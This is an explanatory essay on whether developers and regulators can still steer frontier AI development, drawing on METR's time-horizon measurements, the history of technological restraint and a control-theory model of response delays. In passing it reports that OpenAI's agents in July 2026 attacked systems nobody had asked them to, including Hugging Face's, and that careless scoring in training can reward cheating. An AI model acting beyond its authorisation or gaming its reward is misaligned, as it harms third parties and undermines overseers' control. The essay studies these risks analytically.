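# Can Developers and Regulators Still Steer the Course of AI Development?

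## What does it mean to steer AI development?

Steering artificial intelligence (AI) development means changing its course through decisions that respond to what people observe and come early enough to affect the outcome. That course, or trajectory, includes which AI systems companies build, how capable the systems are, how quickly they arrive and what safeguards apply to them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Governments regulate these companies and also depend on them for tax revenue and for government operations.

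Whether anyone can steer AI development became a pressing question in September 2026, when leaders of the largest frontier companies said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) took both claims seriously in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on authority over AI.

### How a frontier model comes about

Developing a frontier model starts with ordering chips. Companies reserve computing power months or years before they use it, and the sums are large enough to limit their choices later. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone entered agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. At this stage, a company could order less or a government could restrict who may buy the chips, but once the data centres are built,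 there is pressure to use them.

In pretraining, the next stage, engineers run an enormous quantity of text through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The network predicts the next fragment of text, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction slightly, and this repeats a vast number of times. The engineers choose the network's architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but they do not design what forms inside the network. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compared the process to growing a plant, where the grower picks the species and supplies water, light and a trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. Developers can change the inputs, but they find out what they have made mostly by testing it.

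In reinforcement learning, the company has the model attempt tasks, scores each attempt and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Coding and mathematics suit the method because a program can check the answers. Whoever picks the tasks in effect decides what the model becomes good at, and a careless scoring rule can reward cheating.

Staff then use the model to write software, run experiments and help build its successor, often well before the public has access. At this stage, the company could limit what the model can connect to or bar its own researchers from using it. The last stage is release, which the company can delay or restrict to chosen customers. It can also add filters or later withdraw the model, though withdrawal is no longer possible if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that define it) for anyone to download.

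Most of the public argument is about release, probably because outsiders can see it happen. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier decisions, such as which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, may already have made release inevitable.

### Four conditions

Points at which someone could decide otherwise do not amount to steering by themselves. Four conditions have to hold together:

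1. Someone can see the state of things well enough to know that a change is needed.
2. Someone has the authority to decide on the change.
3. A lever exists, meaning some way of acting on AI development, such as chip supply, licensing, liability or a company's own decision to pause.
4. The lever takes effect before the outcome becomes irreversible.

Steering requires all four conditions. OpenAI had the authority and the means to intervene when its engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but they grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A national government has authority and the means to intervene, but only within its borders.

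The condition about time applies to the whole process. Developers or regulators must notice a problem, decide what to do, and have the decision take effect before the outcome can no longer change. A regulator who is slow at only one of these stages can still be too late.

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control similarly, as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. They add accountability for failing to use that ability. Accountability bears on whether people who can steer will do so, whereas the four conditions determine only whether steering is possible.

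Steering AI development is easy to confuse with forecasting or stopping it. Forecasting means predicting where AI is heading, which someone can do without having any means of changing it. Forecasts help with steering, but developers and regulators only need to see far enough ahead to respond in time. Stopping is an extreme form of steering. A company that delays a model by three months to add safeguards has steered without stopping anything.

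Steering AI development also differs from keeping a single AI system under control. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate technical control (whether people can monitor, constrain or stop a system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should). Anthropic's published rules require that its models never resist shutdown. Even if every model obeyed such a rule perfectly, the industry could still build models faster than anyone thought wise, without anyone ordering a shutdown. Institutional control also depends on technical control, because authority to halt a system is of little use if the system can evade the halt.

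### Direction and pace

People can change the course of AI development by altering its direction (what gets built, in what order and with which safeguards) or its pace (how soon it arrives). Amodei's essays show how the emphasis has shifted between the two, at least for one influential developer.

In April 2025 Amodei called the progress of AI "inexorable" but held that people could change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and the details of how they introduce AI to society. As he put it, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." By September 2026 *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was calling on the industry to slow its improvement of capabilities. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) said that the industry needs to "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down". The second essay also outlines legislation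 and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

Amodei's position has changed, but less than the slogans suggest. His 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, already suggested a form of slowing, in which democracies with a lead of one or two years over China could "spend" part of it to let interpretability catch up. Without such a lead, he thought, geopolitical incentives would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". In November 2026 he still called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, but he had come to think that slowing it was necessary, and not just an option for countries that were comfortably ahead.

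Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that since roughly the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wrote that he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so the extra time would have had no good use. Amodei runs one of the companies that would have to slow down, so his view of what is feasible should be treated with some caution. But his point about the use of time holds regardless, because a delay only postpones the dangers if nobody improves the safeguards during it.

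Amodei uses the word "steer" only for direction. On the wider definition, slowing down is also steering, because the speed at which systems arrive is part of the trajectory. Direction and pace are hard to separate in practice. Amodei describes interpretability as being in a race with model intelligence, and a company can respond by assigning more researchers to safety (direction), slowing its work on capabilities (pace), or doing some of each.

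### Loops that correct and loops that amplify

A thermostat is the textbook example of steering by feedback. It measures a room's temperature and compares it with the set-point, the temperature someone has chosen. If the room is too cold, the thermostat switches the heating on, the room warms, and the thermostat measures again. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the deviation. It works without a weather forecast, but only if the thermometer is accurate, the heater is strong enough, and the room does not cool much faster than the heater can respond.

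Other loops amplify changes. If a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up the sound, the amplifier makes the sound louder, and the microphone picks it up again. Within a second or so, the room fills with a howl.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop that could amplify in this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. A model writes code and runs experiments for its developers, so the next model arrives sooner or is better, and that model can take over more of the work on the one after it. In its full form, no human takes part. Progress need not keep accelerating, because if each advance is harder to find than the last, the help from AI may only offset the added difficulty. It is unclear how strong the effect is today. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked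 out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence behind this conclusion.

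To steer AI development, then, people would have to run something like a thermostat around a process that may be speeding itself up.

### How fast the trajectory moves

The most widely cited measure of speed is METR's time horizon. METR takes a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then has an AI model attempt them and fits a curve for the chance of success as a function of the human time. In simplified form the curve is

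p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls off on longer tasks, and h is the 50% time horizon: the length of task at which the model has an even chance. In METR's estimates of January 2026, h was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, of November 2025.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI system can work unattended. An eight-hour horizon also would not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work, because the tasks are self-contained, a computer can score most of them, and the human times are for a skilled person new to the project, such as a freelancer.

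How quickly the horizon doubles matters most for steering. METR (2026) gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the data go; the last column shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at each rate.

| Data from | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

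A rule that takes a year to pass would thus apply to models with a horizon between four and seventeen times as long as when drafting began. The fastest figure is the least certain, because METR published no margin of error for it and the previous version of the task suite gave a doubling time of 109 days for the same period. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) cites MIT Technology Review for a doubling time of about four months, which is close to the figure in the middle row.

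Two outside analysts have since checked the statistics. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed that easier range largely in 2024, which may account for some of the apparent acceleration. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) to Claude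 Opus 4.5 was entirely above that range and still implies a doubling time of a little under four months. That estimate is based on only two models, each with a wide margin of error.

By then the measure was nearing its upper limit. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's researchers introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but that the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgment.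 When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

AI's progress on work inside the companies also looks slower than the charts suggest. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. That is a fast rise, but a year earlier Claude Opus 4.5 already had an even chance of completing METR tasks that would take a person more than five hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that extrapolating METR's trend badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

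Naam's criticism is strong against reading METR's curve as a countdown to AI that does research alone, because research takes a lot of the kind of judgment that models are still bad at. The criticism is weaker for dangers that resemble METR's tasks. A program can often check whether a break-in to a computer system has worked, for example, so the faster curve may be the better guide to how much time there is to respond.

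## Does technology take its own course whatever people choose?

METR's curves measure how fast AI has advanced, but not whether people could have made it advance differently. Technological determinism is a family of views on which they mostly could not. Its first claim is that technology develops by its own logic, with each invention making the next one possible and then almost unavoidable. Its second is that technology shapes society far more than society shapes technology. A person can hold either claim without the other. For example, the printing press may have transformed Europe even if Europeans could have chosen to do without it. The first claim matters more to whether people can steer AI.

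According to the strong form of determinism, people can affect only when a technology is invented and by whom. Its supporters cite simultaneous inventions such as the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for one on the same day in February 1876, so the world would probably have had telephones without either of them. According to the weak form, people face strong pressure to pursue some technologies and lose out if they resist, but they can still influence the order, design and uses of inventions. Amodei's 2025 remark about steering a bus that nobody can stop fits this weaker form.

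Many sociologists and historians reply that societies shape their machines. Their standard example is the bicycle. Young men in the 1870s and 1880s liked the high-wheeled model for its speed, while many other riders found it dangerous. The low model with two equal wheels came to look like the obvious design only after one set of users and makers had prevailed over another.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that both sides can be right, chiefly because they look at different scales. The history of any one machine is full of choices, but over centuries and continents those choices form a trend. Dafoe also proposed a mechanism for the trend that doesn't require technology to have a will of its own. Groups try different techniques for many reasons. Some techniques bring wealth or military power, and the groups that use them conquer their rivals, drive them out of business or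 are copied by them. Eventually, the techniques still in use are the ones that help a group compete, whether or not anyone would have chosen the result.

The mechanism works only when rivals are in contact, the technology gives an advantage large enough to matter, and the losers cannot agree on a rule that holds for everyone. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns restricted gun-making and let its military technology fall behind for two centuries, which it could do safely while it was at peace and had little contact with foreign powers. Within a few decades of the arrival of American warships in 1853, Japan had rebuilt its army and industry on Western lines.

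AI companies compete with each other, as do the United States and China, so the first condition holds for AI. But competition favors relative advantage, and a safety rule that slows every rival equally leaves their positions unchanged. Competition therefore gives no reason to expect such a rule to fail once it binds everyone, though getting every rival bound by it is difficult.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can weaken resistance to it. Dotson (2015) connects determinism with "permissionless innovation", the doctrine that inventors should not need prior approval, and notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in determinist thinking. If nobody can change the outcome, there is little reason to consult the public about it.

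### Too early to know, too late to change

Even where people are free to choose, they may not know enough to choose well until changing course has become difficult. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". The technology is entrenched by then because other things have adapted to it. Someone who wants fewer cars, for instance, has to deal with suburbs built on the assumption that everyone would drive.

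AI shows signs of the same pattern. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave regulators a concrete harm to cite, but by then the industry had already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power.

Collingridge assumed that people would go on making mistakes, so his remedy was to prefer technologies in which mistakes are easy to correct, rather than to rely on better forecasts. He looked at how long it takes to discover and remedy a bad decision, and at the cost of applying the remedy, which he called the control cost. Both tend to be low when a system consists of many small units, fixed costs are modest and alternatives remain available. Genus and Stirling list his warning signs that mistakes will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these signs in nuclear power,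 system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle.

The data centres used for frontier AI show all four warning signs, but the models that run in them are much easier to correct, as long as the company hosts them itself and has not published their weights. Collingridge's advice would therefore favour hosted models and staged releases even if people could not agree on how dangerous AI is.

He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast high demand and build large power stations. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast appears to have been right. An AI company would be in a similar circle if it ordered too many chips for fear of running short and then looked for ways to use them.

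Later critics found the dilemma too simple. Genus and Stirling report the objection that there is a long middle period when engineers and users are still working out what a technology is for and can still change it. They add that Collingridge never explained how the people a technology affects would gain influence over powerful incumbents, and that his preference for small, reversible steps is poorly suited to problems that need urgent, large-scale change, such as climate change.

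The second criticism is the more serious one for AI. Trial and error works only if people can survive the errors and have enough time between trials to learn from them. At the pace of progress shown in METR's curves, companies may replace a model before a regulator finishes studying it.

The dilemma does not always hold, though. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, makes the milder claim that the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control are often in tension. It divides the capacity for control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A government could build at least the first three before it knows which harm it will need them for.

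### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that a technology can become entrenched through many sensible choices by individual buyers, without a planner making a bad decision. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a contest between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the steps.

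Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each must choose on arrival and keeps what they choose. For someone who prefers B, the two options are worth

A: a + s·n(A)  B: b + s·n(B)

where b is larger than a, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers who have already adopted each technology, and s is the value that each earlier adoption adds. This buyer gives up B and takes A once

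n(A) − n(B) > (b − a) / s

Suppose that these buyers prefer B by 8 units, the other half prefer A by the same margin, and each adoption by which a technology leads adds 0.1 unit to its appeal. The buyers who prefer B switch when A's lead passes 8/0.1, or 80. Until one technology leads by more than 80, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead is as likely to move towards A as towards B with each adoption. Once either technology's lead passes 80, every newcomer picks it and the other never recovers. With these numbers, lock-in takes about 6,500 adoptions on average, and either technology is equally likely to win.

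Reversing the outcome costs much more once A's lead has grown. At a lead of 100, A is worth 10 units more to a buyer who prefers B by 8, so a subsidy of just over 2 units wins that buyer back. At a lead of 1,000, the subsidy must be just over 92. Shrinking the lead costs more, because the subsidy must also win over buyers who prefer A, which takes just over 18 units each at a lead of 100 and 108 at a lead of 1,000. Paying every newcomer just enough to choose B until the lead is back to 80 would cost about 340 units in the first case and 57,000 in the second, and either technology could still win after that.

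Arthur's result counts against strong determinism. Someone who knew everything about the two technologies and the buyers' tastes still couldn't predict the winner, because it depends on which buyers happened to arrive first. The winner need not be the better technology. In Arthur's historical example, petrol car engines gained their decisive edge over steam in North America between about 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead. His better-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, is weaker because other economists have disputed the evidence that a rival layout was much faster.

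The same result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to steer late, because a modest tax or subsidy that could tip the contest early on does almost nothing after lock-in. Lock-in is probably less final in practice than in the model, which assumes that the benefits of adoption never level off. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market where those benefits do level off. The model also covers only the choice between rival ways of doing the same job, not whether a society could refuse both.

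### What kind of AI

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argues that people can choose the direction of AI development as well as the amount. Developers can build systems that take over workers' tasks, or ones that make workers better at their jobs and create new tasks for them, such as a tool that helps an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Developers pursue the research they expect to bring profit and prestige, both of which depend partly on policy. Acemoglu thinks that the American tax system favours spending on machines over employees, and that the leading companies' ambition to match human abilities pushes research further towards replacing workers. A government could change the taxes and fund other research without reducing total innovation.

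Dafoe's mechanism suggests that if replacing workers makes a company more competitive, companies that do it will displace those that don't. Acemoglu counters that a lot of automation is only "so-so", meaning that the machine is barely more productive than the worker it replaces and the employer profits mainly because of how the government taxes labour. Changing the tax rules would then sacrifice little output. This is plausible for automated telephone menus and self-service checkouts, but it becomes less so as AI improves, because a system that clearly outperforms the worker would be worth buying under any reasonable tax.

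A general-purpose model can help a programmer or replace one, and the employer decides which. For these models, the choice that Acemoglu describes is made more in the workplace than in the laboratory, and governments can influence the workplace through measures such as employment law and procurement. However, his argument is mainly about wages and the distribution of power, and redirecting AI towards helping workers would not by itself slow its arrival.

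### Technologies that people slowed or refused

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists many useful things that people have turned down, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and large parts of medical research. Such cases would be rare if technology took its own course whatever people chose. According to Grace, the US drug regulator barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year. People also leave useful discoveries undeveloped for no good reason. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

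Some of these examples are weaker evidence than others, since people may drop a technology because it is a bad investment. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test, looking for cases in which someone could expect substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is a candidate. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts its value at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Four older cases better show what restraint requires.

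**Recombinant DNA.** In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared dangers failed to appear. This was the kind of correctable decision Collingridge favored. The agreement was possible because the field was small, its leaders knew each other, public money paid for most of the research, and there was almost no industry yet. AI research may have been in a comparable position in the early 2010s. Today private companies with investors to satisfy fund frontier research, though the number of companies whose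 agreement would matter is still small.

**Human germline editing.** Editing an embryo's genes also changes what its descendants inherit. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a court in China sent him to prison the next year. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued the technology, even though it might make them more competitive, and that they held back without explicit coordination. They did so largely because the idea revolted doctors and the public, and because the temptation was weak. Parents can avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos, and a country that wanted cleverer citizens would wait decades for the results. AI, by contrast, brings rewards within months, and using it carries little stigma.

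**Supersonic airliners.** The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land. The Anglo-French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mostly across the Atlantic. This is the weakest of the four cases as evidence of restraint, because voters could hear a sonic boom, the manufacturers depended on public money, and the aircraft burned so much fuel that it might have failed anyway. Such restrictions can also be reversed, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to repeal the ban. Governments have some leverage over AI companies, which need electricity and building permits, but these companies have far more eager customers than Concorde had.

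**Nuclear weapons.** At first the atomic bomb followed Dafoe's mechanism closely. The United States built it because it feared Germany would do so first, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested their own by 1964. After that the spread slowed, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more could have built them. A treaty in force since 1970 provides for inspections, American security guarantees gave allies less reason to want a bomb, and the plants that make weapons-grade material are expensive and hard to hide. Grace considers this an impressive feat of coordination, but allows that the weapons may just not be very useful.

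AI shares part of the physical bottleneck that nuclear weapons have, since few companies can make the most advanced chips and large data centres are easy to see. But unlike weapons-grade uranium, those chips have many ordinary uses, and anyone who obtains a finished model's weights can copy them.

The four cases are enough to refute strong determinism, but they are weaker evidence that people can steer AI. The first three technologies gave whoever pursued them little immediate advantage over a rival. AI looks more like the fourth, which the great powers pursued before placing most of the restraints on everyone else. Grace's list is also limited evidence, because it collects successes and doesn't count failed attempts at restraint.

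Grace's partial answer is that if a kind of AI would probably ruin its own makers, building it offers them no advantage, so they have no temptation to resist and no treaty is needed to stop them. But this depends on what the makers believe. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent, and thinks a rival will go ahead anyway, may still decide to build.

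## What does control theory say about steering something that speeds up?

The biologists who met at Asilomar had several months to prepare, and their field did not get far ahead of them in that time. Restraint is harder when a technology keeps growing while people deliberate. Engineers face a similar problem with some machines, which move away from their intended state faster and faster unless they are corrected. Control theory is the mathematics of keeping such systems in the state people want.

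A driver trying to stay in a lane illustrates the basic terms. The car's state is its position, heading and speed, and the set-point is the middle of the lane. The system is observable if the driver can work out the state from what she sees and feels, which she can't do in thick fog. It is controllable if the wheel and pedals can bring the car to any state she wants, which they can't do on ice. Delay is the time between the car drifting and her correction taking effect. Her control effort is limited because the wheels turn only so far and the brakes grip only so hard.

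Some limits apply no matter how good the controller is. Automatic Control LTH's *Fundamental Limitations* (2019), a lecture from Lund University in Sweden, lists instability and time delays among them. AI development may involve both.

### A model with one equation

Let x be the gap between what AI systems can do and what the safeguards around them can handle. The set-point is a gap of zero. A simple equation for how the gap changes is

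dx/dt = a·x + u

The left side is how fast the gap widens. The term a·x means that a gap nobody works on grows in proportion to its size, like a debt at compound interest. The term u is corrective effort, such as security work or better monitoring, and is negative when it narrows the gap. If the gap doubles in time T when left alone, then a = ln 2 / T, or about 0.69/T.

Engineers use the same equation for other things that grow. Sala's teaching video *Unstable 1st order system (bioreactor)*, from the Polytechnic University of Valencia, applies it to microbes in a tank, with a = 0.4.

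Nobody has measured x for AI, and it has no agreed unit. METR's doubling times, from 89 days to about seven months, are for task length, and a model that handles tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as far ahead of its safeguards. The doubling times only illustrate possible values of a, and the results below matter more for their form than for their exact numbers.

The equation also understates the difficulty, because in it a gap of zero stays at zero without any effort. If capabilities double every few months and safeguards improve only when somebody works on them, holding the gap at zero would take more work every month.

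### How long a response can take

The simplest policy is to respond in proportion to the gap, so doubling the gap doubles the effort. If the response has no delay, u = −k·x, where k is the strength of the response. The equation becomes dx/dt = (a − k)·x, and the gap shrinks whenever k is larger than a. Sala works through this case for the microbes.

Now suppose that each response takes effect only after a delay τ, so that u(t) = −k·x(t − τ). To shrink the gap, developers still have to order corrections at a rate above a·x, so they order more than aτ·x in total before the first correction takes effect. If aτ is 1 or more, that total exceeds the whole gap, so the response overshoots and the system never settles. In policy, overshooting might mean rules far stricter than the danger calls for, followed by a backlash.

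An exact calculation gives the same limit. On the border between settling and running away, the gap swings back and forth by a constant amount. Putting x = cos(ωt) into the equation, where ω is the speed of the swing, gives two conditions:

k·cos(ωτ) = a  and  k·sin(ωτ) = ω

Dividing the second by the first gives

tan(ωτ) / (ωτ) = 1 / (aτ)

For angles between 0 and 90 degrees, the left side is always greater than 1, so the equation has a solution there only if aτ is less than 1. That solution gives the strongest response that still works, and k = a gives the weakest. These two limits converge as aτ approaches 1, and beyond that no value of k works. The delay must be shorter than 1/a, which is T/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. This limit is 128 days if the gap doubles every 89 days, 5.8 months if it doubles every four months, and 10 months if it doubles every seven.

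A delay just under the maximum would leave little room for error in choosing k. With a delay of half the maximum, developers can choose any k between a and about 2.5 times a. At 90% of the maximum, the upper end falls to about 1.17 times a. An engineer can tune a valve that finely, but a legislature probably could not set policy with such precision.

The limit of 1.44 doubling times assumes that developers respond only to the size of the gap, that the growth rate is constant, and that effort has no ceiling. If developers also respond to how fast the gap is changing, the same kind of calculation gives a limit twice as long, about 2.9 doubling times. Chemical engineers face this problem with unstable reactors, and Hwang and Hwang derive formulas for the full set of workable settings for a controller that responds to a gap's size, history and rate of change.

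Developers can do better still by forecasting the gap and responding to the size it will have when the response lands:

x(t + τ) = x(t)·2^(τ/T) + the effect of corrections already on their way

A perfect forecast would remove the limit on delay. But any error in measuring today's gap grows in the forecast by the same factor as the gap itself, which is 8 with a 12-month delay and a four-month doubling time. Getting the doubling time wrong causes similar problems. If the gap really doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold in a year, and a forecast based on four months is too low by half. With a three-month delay, the same mistake makes the forecast only 16% too low, so forecasting works best for those who can already act quickly.

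### The point of no return

So far the model has put no limit on how strongly developers can respond. In practice they have only so many security engineers and so much computing power for safety work, and a government can impose only the restrictions that the law allows. If U is the greatest possible effort, then at full effort the gap x changes at a rate of a·x − U, so it shrinks only while x is below U/a. Full effort cancels growth when x equals U/a, but above that the gap widens whatever anyone does, so in this model U/a is the point of no return.

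*Control Limitations for Unstable Plants* (Skogestad, Havre and Larsson, 2002) reports the same kind of limit in a much wider class of linear systems. An unstable system needs a minimum amount of active correction, and stabilising it may be impossible if noise or disturbances raise that amount above what the equipment can deliver. Developers who normally keep the gap well below U/a could therefore still lose control of it after one large shock.

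Recovery takes longer the closer the gap is to the point of no return, U/a. Full effort closes the gap in one doubling time from half of U/a, 3.3 doubling times from 90%, and 6.6 from 99%. If the gap doubles every four months, recovery takes four months, 13 months or more than two years of maximum effort, which few companies or governments would keep up.

A delay moves the deadline forward, because the gap goes on growing until the response takes effect. To be in time, developers or regulators must decide while x is below

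(U/a) · 2^(−τ/T)

With a 12-month delay and a four-month doubling time, the gap doubles three times before a decision takes effect, so the decision must come while the gap is below one eighth of the point of no return. The fraction is about 30% with a seven-month doubling time and about 6% with an 89-day doubling time. At those levels the problem may still look small, and people who call for full effort are likely to seem alarmist.

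In the formula, doubling U also doubles the point of no return, so the gap takes one more doubling time to reach it. If the gap doubles every four months, a government that takes a year to act could gain as much by acting four months sooner as by doubling its maximum effort.

### When growth itself accelerates

Both results assume that a stays constant. If AI helps to build the next AI, a may rise, which would shorten the longest workable delay, 1/a. If a rises without limit, 1/a eventually drops below any fixed delay.

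Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A regulator who responds within three months is at first well within the limit of 5.8 months. After seven doublings, or about 21 months, the limit has fallen to 2.8 months, so a three-month response is too slow.

AI can also speed up safety work. If U rises in step with a, the point of no return stays where it is. But the delay still does more harm than before, because the gap doubles more times before a response takes effect.

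The most contested assumption is that *a*, the gap's growth rate, will keep rising. METR found that speed at Anthropic had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). This suggests that *a* has already risen. If *a* had doubled too, the longest workable delay would have halved.

One rise in a does not mean that a will keep rising. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* also cites an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, a levels off, and a regulator who can respond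 within 1/a when a is at its highest never becomes too slow. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

The first two results don't depend on this dispute. They hold for ordinary exponential growth.

### The waiting period

Developers can work on safeguards, which changes u, or slow the growth of capabilities, which lowers a. Lowering a both lengthens the workable delay and raises the point of no return. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a rule that would lower a. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The law would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

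Anthropic adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research to develop upcoming models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

If one model takes 120 days to help produce the next, and a 60-day wait adds its full length to every cycle, each cycle takes 180 days and progress runs at two thirds of its former speed. Assuming the gap's growth slows by the same proportion, a gap that would have doubled every four months doubles every six.

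| Wait | Slowdown | Doubling time of the gap | Longest workable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 months | 5.8 months |
| 14 days | 10% | 4.5 months | 6.4 months |
| 60 days | 33% | 6 months | 8.7 months |
| 90 days | 43% | 7 months | 10 months |

The benefit is greater for those who are slower to act. With a 60-day wait, a regulator with a 12-month delay could decide when the gap is three times as large as before and still be in time. This is because the point of no return is 1.5 times as high, and the gap doubles twice during those 12 months instead of three times.

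The real slowdown is probably smaller. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the proposal with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model that has already completed its waiting period, which is only slightly behind the new one. By comparison, a true one-third slowdown would add six months to anything otherwise a year away.

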